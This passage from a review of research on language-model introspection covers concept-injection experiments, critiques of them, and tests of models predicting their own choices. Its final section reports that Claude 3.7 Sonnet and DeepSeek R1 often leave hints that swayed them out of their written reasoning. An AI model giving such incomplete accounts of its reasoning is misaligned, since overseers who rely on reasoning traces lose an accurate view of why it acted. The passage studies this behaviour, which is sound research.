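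He calls this earlier prediction an "intention", rightly keeping the word in quotation marks. Suppose that after the sentence about the painting the network gives "art" a probability of 0.3, "crooked" 0.25 and "frame" 0.1. If the random draw picks "frame", the model will answer "frame", but the network had no earlier commitment to that word, and an intention requires one. The network was more like Ruth when she was still deciding whether to have a cigarette. The comparison with intention is better when one word has a probability close to 1.

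Suppose a friend plays Ruth a recording in which she says "bread" and asks whether she meant to. She might remember having been about to say it, or she might remember only that she had been thinking about sandwiches and conclude that she probably meant it. The second answer would depend on a real earlier state of her mind, but not on an intention to say the word. Lindsey's injection could similarly give the model either an apparent intention to say the word or only an apparent earlier thought about bread. He recorded the vector when the model was about to start writing about bread, which slightly favours a prior intention, but bread was also the topic of the conversation at that moment.

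Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests how to separate representing a concept from being about to write the word for it. He told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations moved towards the vector for that word, and further than when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4.1 this trace faded by the last layer, so it had hardly any effect on what the model wrote. Researchers could fill in "aquariums" as the model's next reply and ask whether it had meant to say it. If the model called the word an accident, that would be evidence that its answers depend on what it was about to write. If it said it had meant the word, its answers would seem to depend only on whether the word fits what was going on earlier.

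Whichever is right, the model's claim to have meant "bread" is grounded, because without the injection it would usually have answered differently. The claim is also false, because Lindsey wrote the word. An outsider can therefore make a report false by changing the state it depends on, even though the report still depends on that state.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

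A reply counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread", and it could then infer the injection from the word it had written. Opus 4.1 sometimes identified the injection this way. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. After an injection of "oceans", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean was calm.

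An injection might make a model say yes more often. Lindsey checked this by injecting vectors while asking 20 questions with the answer no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not produce more yeses. A model might also claim to detect a thought so that it can write about the injected concept. But when Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

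If Opus 4.1 went through 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and answered yes in 20 of the injection trials and no in all the others, every yes would be right, but only 100 of the 180 noes (56%) would be. A yes would therefore be good evidence of an injection, while a no would be little more reliable than a coin toss. In terms of self-transparency, the model would be much closer to infallible about injections than to omniscient about them. Even its yeses may be less reliable than they look, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in the 100 trials without an injection.

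### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions.

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state.
3. Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not through words that the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the network registers that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

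A model that has learned to call itself a language model meets the first condition but not the second, because it would repeat the phrase whatever was going on inside it. The third condition excludes a model that infers its state from outward evidence, as Ruth would if she saw the empty glass in her hand and concluded that she wanted water. To illustrate the fourth, Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to write "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and then writes "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true and grounded, but it doesn't meet the fourth condition because the network never represented its own state.

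This is why Lindsey asked whether the model detected a thought. An impulse to write "bread" does not by itself make the model answer yes, so some further step must connect the impulse to the answer. He accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. He also says his experiments don't address whether models have subjective experience.

### Apples

When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it both noticed that a concept had been injected and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models do these separately and that only the noticing is introspection. They injected 821 concepts into two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The percentages exclude incoherent replies.

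| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the concept at any layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen claimed to detect a thought and named the wrong one, it named "apple" 3,542 times out of 4,733. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. The models seem to have fallen back on a stock answer. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told only "Name a word", and its other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to what had been injected, we would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread".

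Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct answers to the injection itself, which was still pushing the model towards "bread" while it wrote its reply. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept correctly much less often. They also tried replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by only up to 11.4, and it caused no false alarms.

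They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in that the model has a real signal that something has happened, but the signal does not indicate what it was, and the model then supplies a plausible account.

The detection rates may overstate how well models introspect. At one setting where Qwen seemed to introspect well, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection, so its claims to detect injections at those layers are not evidence of introspection.

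In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced the process inside another public model, Gemma3-27B. Parts of the network that respond to an injection switch off other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends largely on different parts of the network, in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

The ability to detect injections appears late in a model's training. Before Google trained Gemma to behave as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish the model at each stage, detection without false alarms first appeared after training on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. Nobody had corrected these models' reports of injected concepts the way Sellars's Jones corrected Dick's reports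 of his thoughts, so the models must have acquired the ability as a by-product of learning something else.

The same training may also lower detection rates. When Macar and colleagues removed the component of Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. Some of the earlier denials therefore probably came from training the model to deny having inner states, rather than from a failure to register the injection.

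### Whether noticing something odd is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even noticing an injection counts as introspection. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the network must represent something *about* those states as well as use them. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would detect many injections correctly, but few people would say it was monitoring its own thoughts.

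Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In these, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input words did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. When they scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

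Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without an injection. But the model was also in an unusual state on every injection trial, so it could have succeeded by detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, in which they made no injection and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of many correct detections and very few false alarms, but they also often classified the new trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, Llama did hardly better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

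This is good evidence that the models' reports don't track injections in particular, but weaker evidence against introspection. A person with a fever may know that they feel ill without knowing whether they have flu or food poisoning. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could detect a state without knowing its source, and conclude only that nobody has yet shown that these models have such a monitor.

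Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting a change inside oneself is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. They changed the task so that a general sense that something is wrong would be less useful for passing it. The model saw ten tokens and had to say which one the researchers had injected a concept into, or that they had injected nothing. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

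| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These models are small, and the test used the concepts they had located most accurately in earlier trials. When Zou and colleagues inserted a concept as an ordinary word instead of injecting it, the models rarely named its position. So, unlike the models of Singh and colleagues, they didn't confuse the text with the injection. But one more word in a list is a much milder disturbance than an announced obsession.

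Zou and colleagues also found attention heads that affect whether the model reports an injection, and one or two others that help to select the position. When they combined the first group's activity from a trial with an injection in one position with the second group's activity from a trial with an injection in another, the model usually reported the position from the second group's trial. Switching off the first group's response made the model answer "none" even when information about position was still available. These results show in some detail how an internal change becomes a report. They leave open whether the process counts as a representation of the model's own state, because a burglar alarm with a separate light for each room also has one part that triggers the bell and another that shows the location.

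An injection may also be unusually easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences by injecting a vector four times as large as the typical activations. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from later activations. In a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time.

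The injection leaves traces through the network that almost any mechanism could detect, so a model could report it without having access to much else in the network. Similarly, a person can tell which finger has been hit without being able to explain why they chose to marry their spouse.

### Predicting oneself

None of these experiments involves asking a model to explain a choice. To assess such explanations, we would like to know whether a model can describe its own way of choosing better than an observer who has seen the same choices.

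In 2024 experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same behavioural data to predict the first. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald questioned this explanation in 2025, after testing what publicly available models report about their knowledge of language. A model predicts another model better the more alike the two are, and every model is most like itself. Suppose model A predicts its own answers correctly 70% of the time, a near-copy of A predicts them 69% of the time, and an unrelated model 50%. Similarity could explain almost all of A's lead over the unrelated model, with little need for special access to itself.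 In the models they tested, Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

The two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But the two groups disagree about what the advantage would show. If Ruth had an identical twin who could predict Ruth's behavior as reliably as Ruth could, the twin would probably do it by imagining herself in the same situation. Perhaps Ruth does that too, in which case she would be using her mind to make the prediction without observing it. Singh and colleagues note that the models in the 2024 study may likewise have simulated their own processing. In a later paper, Song, Lederman and others proposed that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that requires no more computation and is available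 to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models that had been given no special training. In one task, the model had to predict a particular word of its reply before writing it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The comparison was with other models in general, not with near-copies, so the result doesn't answer Song and colleagues.

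In another task, Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this is a more careful look at the dilemma. If so, the model predicted its decision much as Evans's thinker answers a question about his beliefs, by considering the matter itself. But its answer was still a forecast, and a woman can correctly predict that she will give the money back once she has thought about it without having decided to.

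### Preferences that researchers had trained

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked whether the same parts of a network produce both a choice and the model's account of it. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. For example, one character, Gregor Samsa, needed a washing machine, and the researchers gave him a random weight for each of five features, including noise and price. During training, the model was shown which of two machines he would choose, but never the weights.

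The researchers then worked out the model's actual weights from its choices, as Morris and colleagues had done with people renting homes. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't infer the weights from them.

| Qwen3-32B | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between its choices and the secret weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
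| Correlation between its reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it became able to report how it was choosing, which nobody had trained it to do. Most of the smaller models learned to choose nearly as well but never gave accurate reports. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports tended to be the opposite of the truth, and Atkinson and colleagues don't know why.

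They suspect that the change in the 32B model depended on where it stored the preferences, because this information moved five or six layers earlier between the two stages. If the network computes Samsa's preferences only in its late layers, they may be available too late for the parts that put them into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which forced it to store the preferences early. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained every layer.

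They then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that didn't require reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but one gave accurate reports and the other gave inaccurate ones. For each model, they estimated how much each component of the newly trained part contributed to choices and to reports. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists of contributions match, with 1 meaning the same pattern. If three components contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choices and 2, 1 and 1 to reports, the similarity is about 0.90. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3 to reports instead, it is 0.1.

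The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others. Switching on only the components that mattered most for one task also restored performance on the other, and this took 8 to 12 times fewer components in the accurate reporters than in the others.

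The two groups overlap, so the measure can't be used to decide whether to believe a particular model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", like the man who answers "the bus" out of habit and happens to be right. They also studied very simple preferences. A check on the newer Gemma-4 models found accurate reports only in the 31B version. The preferences were again stored early, but without the long delay.

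The weight a model reports is a standing tendency rather than an intention, and the model may have stored it as a fact about itself, just as a man might know he always buys the cheapest wine without noticing himself do it. But this experiment provides evidence that the studies of people choosing homes lacked. Those people might have been interpreting their own inner speech, whereas the accurate Qwen models had no earlier speech to interpret, and the researchers could see that the report and the choice drew on many of the same components.

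### Reasoning traces that leave out a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader can treat this reasoning trace as Ericsson and Simon treated what people said while thinking aloud, hoping it contains the considerations that led to the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 mentions what influenced their answers. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and R1 in about 39%.

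Like the shoppers who never mentioned position, the models left out something that had influenced them. The shoppers' omission is easier to understand, because few people would think of position as a reason for anything, whereas the professor's opinion was stated in the question. The rest of the trace can still be true, since a model might have been drawn to an answer by the hint and then found a sound argument for it. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose B will see only the argument, not the influence of the professor's opinion. If the trace ends by giving B as the answer, and the model then answers B, the reader has still learned correctly what the model was going to say.

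Writing out its reasoning can also make a model's account of itself more accurate. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before reporting its weights, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at the early stage of training when its immediate reports were poor. They tested only this model. It might have used the trace to imagine a few of Samsa's choices and infer from them what he cared about. If so, it failed Lindsey's third condition, since anyone reading the trace could have drawn the same conclusion.
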